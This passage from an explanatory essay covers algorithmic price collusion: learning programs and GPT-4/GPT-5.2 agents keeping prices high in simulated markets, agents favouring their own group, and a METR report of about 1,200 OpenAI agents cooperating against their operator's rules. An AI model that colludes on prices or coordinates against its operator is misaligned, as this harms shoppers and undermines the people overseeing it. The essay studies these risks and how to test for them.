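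High prices could have come from the programs failing to find the most profitable price rather than from punishment, so Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make punishment effective. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish a cut, and their profits were only slightly above what the coarse grid of prices alone could produce. Programs that gave the next round a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.95 had little reason to avoid later punishment, and their profit gain fell to 16%, of which the grid could account for about 12 points. In the main setting, each program made the best possible response to the other in about half of the sessions, and the average loss from imperfect responses was only 0.2%.

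This is second-party punishment, because the seller that punishes a price cut is the one that loses customers to it. Punishing may not reduce the punisher's profit. If the first seller stays at $1.66, the second earns about $30 by lowering its price to $1.55 and $20 by holding at $1.92. With two sellers, neither can leave the punishing to somebody else. Individual advantage therefore explains the result well, without rival groups or norms learned from human text. Nothing suggests that the programs regard a price cut as wrong, so their rule is a norm only under a behavioural definition like Heyes's.

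Punishment can stabilise almost any rule, including a rule among sellers to keep prices high. Unusually, customers benefit while this punishment lasts, because prices fall, and they lose when every seller obeys the rule.

The main reason to doubt that such programs would collude in real markets was that they learned slowly. In a typical setting they took about 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour, though prices began to rise much sooner. Adding competitors reduced collusion, but it remained substantial with three or four sellers.

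### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models avoid the long wait because developers train them before a shop starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own notes from the previous round.

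The researchers compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. With both prompts, prices ended above the competitive level. Agents with the profit prompt charged more and earned close to monopoly profits, while those with the undercutting prompt charged an average of $1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

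In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the profit prompt. The average price was $1.79, 22% above the competitive price. Profits rose 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, less than in Calvano and colleagues' simulations but after only a few hundred rounds. In a follow-up study, the same group found this tendency to varying degrees in Claude and Gemini models. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had already found that language-model agents divided a market, as agents did in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models communicated with each other to collude.

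It is less clear that punishment keeps the language models' prices high. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, GPT-4 agents with the profit prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and those with the undercutting prompt about 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But under the demand formula, a seller that chose its most profitable response each round would charge about 4 cents less, so the agents' average response was weaker than one aimed only at immediate profit. The agents could still have responded harshly to a few large cuts without this showing in the averages.

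The agents' written plans are better evidence that the prospect of punishment matters. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When the researchers went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent's price rose by an average of 4 cents. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. Plans to avoid a price war therefore raise prices, even if price wars seldom happen.

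### When agents know that the outsiders are human

In these experiments, the agents saw customers only as a number of units sold. Agents may behave differently when they know they are dealing with people, and *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* provides some evidence that they do. The researchers divided 64 agents into two groups. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, ranging from the best for one recipient to the best for the other. The task had three versions, which differed in how much an outsider lost for each point an insider gained.

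When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group in all three versions. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, although no real people took part, the favouritism disappeared and agents chose options near the middle. The favouritism could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human.

The paper attributes the agents' restraint to a learned norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when models recognise that someone is a person. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test where the restraint came from. Chen's objection to tasks where agents have nothing to lose also applies here, because the agents couldn't keep any of the points. An agent that gives people an equal share in such a task might not do so when fairness lowers its profit. And if its restraint depends on recognising people, it may do little to protect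 shoppers whom a pricing agent knows only through sales figures.

Agents that act against people's wishes can also develop rules for dealing with one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated against their operator's rules for several days in July 2026. They adopted conventions under which an agent could own a piece of work, place a hold on changes to it or veto a proposal. Agents often respected these conventions but sometimes broke them, and others then complained, undid the change or posted a veto. METR describes no penalty for any breach. Most of the conventions protected the agents' joint work, although one agent vetoed, on ethical grounds, a plan to email an outsider, and the agent that had suggested the plan complied.

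### Whether people's choices would keep the norms in line

There is a good argument that agents' norms would come to serve people anyway. People train agents and choose which ones to use, and a norm that harmed people would have to survive both. The agents in the allocation experiment already treated supposed humans more fairly than they treated other agents, and users can abandon an agent that treats them badly. By contrast, outsiders seldom got to decide which human tribes survived. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point with their comparison to domestication.

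The argument from training is weaker because human writing also contains the norms of sellers. Fish and colleagues describe a study of human managers in which those with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with lower skills undercut competitors and got into more price wars. A model that has learned to give competent business advice may also have learned from people like the higher-skilled managers to avoid price wars. Nobody has traced models' tendency to do this to particular training data. Fish and colleagues suggest that models could pick it up from published research and court cases about price-fixing, in which case efforts to stop collusion might teach models to collude.

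Selection by customers has a different weakness, because customers can reward only what they can see. They can see prices, and they reward low ones. In the market described above, a seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 sells 62 units to the other's 22. Those extra sales tempt sellers to cut prices, and punishing price cuts is meant to remove that temptation. Once both sellers charge $1.79, customers have no cheaper seller to reward and can only buy less. They also have no way of knowing that competition would have produced a price of $1.47.

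Merchants, not shoppers, choose the pricing agents, and merchants mainly see profits. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms would quickly dismiss a program that was bad at maximising profit, so the surviving programs would include those that are good at keeping prices high. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This doesn't establish collusion, since better estimates of what customers will pay could also raise margins.

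Which agents merchants prefer depends on whose results they compare. When Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit prompt with one given the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent charged less and earned more. A merchant who compares results with a direct competitor would therefore switch to the undercutting prompt, which helps shoppers. But two sellers that both use the profit prompt earn more than two that both use the undercutting prompt. A software company that compares its clients across many separate markets could notice this and supply the profit prompt to all of them. In this case, selection protects customers when it acts between individual sellers but harms them when it acts between groups of sellers.

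Even a merchant who wants to compete fairly can't easily check what an agent will do. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it wouldn't. But agents running on a GPT-4 model had reached high prices without anyone asking them to collude, so asking the model is a poor test. The problem isn't limited to prices, since charging for length in the simulated arithmetic market accidentally favoured inaccurate agents.

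People can also punish sellers through the law. However, antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, and these agents make none. A company may not know what strategy its software has learned. Officials could still hold the company responsible. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Regulators would still have to detect the collusion, which is hard in a real market because nobody knows for certain what the competitive price would be. That price is known in a simulated market, so developers or regulators could test pairs of agents there before release and reject those that consistently charge more. Such tests would let people select against a harm that shoppers can't see, although someone would have to design them and make companies act on the results.

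The tests would also have to cover the prompts that merchants use, since a few sentences changed GPT-4's prices considerably. It's hard to predict which sentences will help. Fish and colleagues added an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have made agents more willing to undercut each other and risk a price war. But the average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.
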